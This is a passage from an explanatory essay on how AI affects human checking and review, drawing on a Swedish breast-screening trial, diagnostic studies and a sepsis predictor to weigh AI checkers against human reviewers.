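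Giving panel members assistants from different companies would probably help only a little, because those assistants share many errors. It would be better for at least one member to work without AI and for everyone to write down their objections before the discussion. The evidence is the earlier research on correlated errors and group decisions.

### When AI does the checking

All of these remedies take time, and AI may be able to do much of the checking itself. The best example is breast screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. AI supported the radiologists in one group, and two radiologists read each scan in the other. Radiologists with AI had 44% less reading to do, largely because most scans no longer needed a second reader. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

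In this trial, an AI replaced a human second opinion on a large scale, and the results improved. The trial also tracked cancers found between screenings, which would have revealed errors that the AI and the radiologist both missed. These cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it).

Keeping a person involved can even reduce accuracy. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

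A more accurate AI can also make up for weaker reviewers. The number of errors that get through is

errors missed = tasks × AI's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

If an AI makes mistakes in 5% of 1,000 tasks and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, ten errors get through. If the reviewer's skill declines and they miss two-fifths, 20 get through. But if the AI's error rate also falls to 2%, only eight get through, fewer than at the start. Skill loss would then matter less than people who worry about it think, unless the remaining errors are the most harmful or the hardest to see.

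Even so, someone has to test whether the AI checker works. The Swedish researchers could do this because missed cancers eventually show up. Checks on a hiring system or a research plan may have no such outcome to compare with, or none for many years. Sánchez also describes an AI system that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

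Using one AI to check another is only a partial safeguard, because models often accept the same false claims. People are most useful as checkers where their mistakes differ from the models', and those mistakes will differ less if people have learned most of what they know from the same models.

Other decisions depend on what people want. The shop's owner has to choose between overselling occasionally and making every customer wait a little longer. A screening program has to decide how many healthy women to call back to find one more cancer. An AI can estimate the consequences of each option, but the people affected may disagree about which is acceptable, and someone has to listen to them and take responsibility for the decision.

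If AI takes over the routine checks, people will face mostly the hard cases, such as conflicting results from two AI checkers or a failure nobody can explain, and they will have had fewer ordinary cases to learn from. Most airline pilots will never experience a real engine failure, so airlines make every pilot practice engine failures in a simulator. Reviewers could likewise work through old failures whose causes are known, and argue about what went wrong before they learn the answer.
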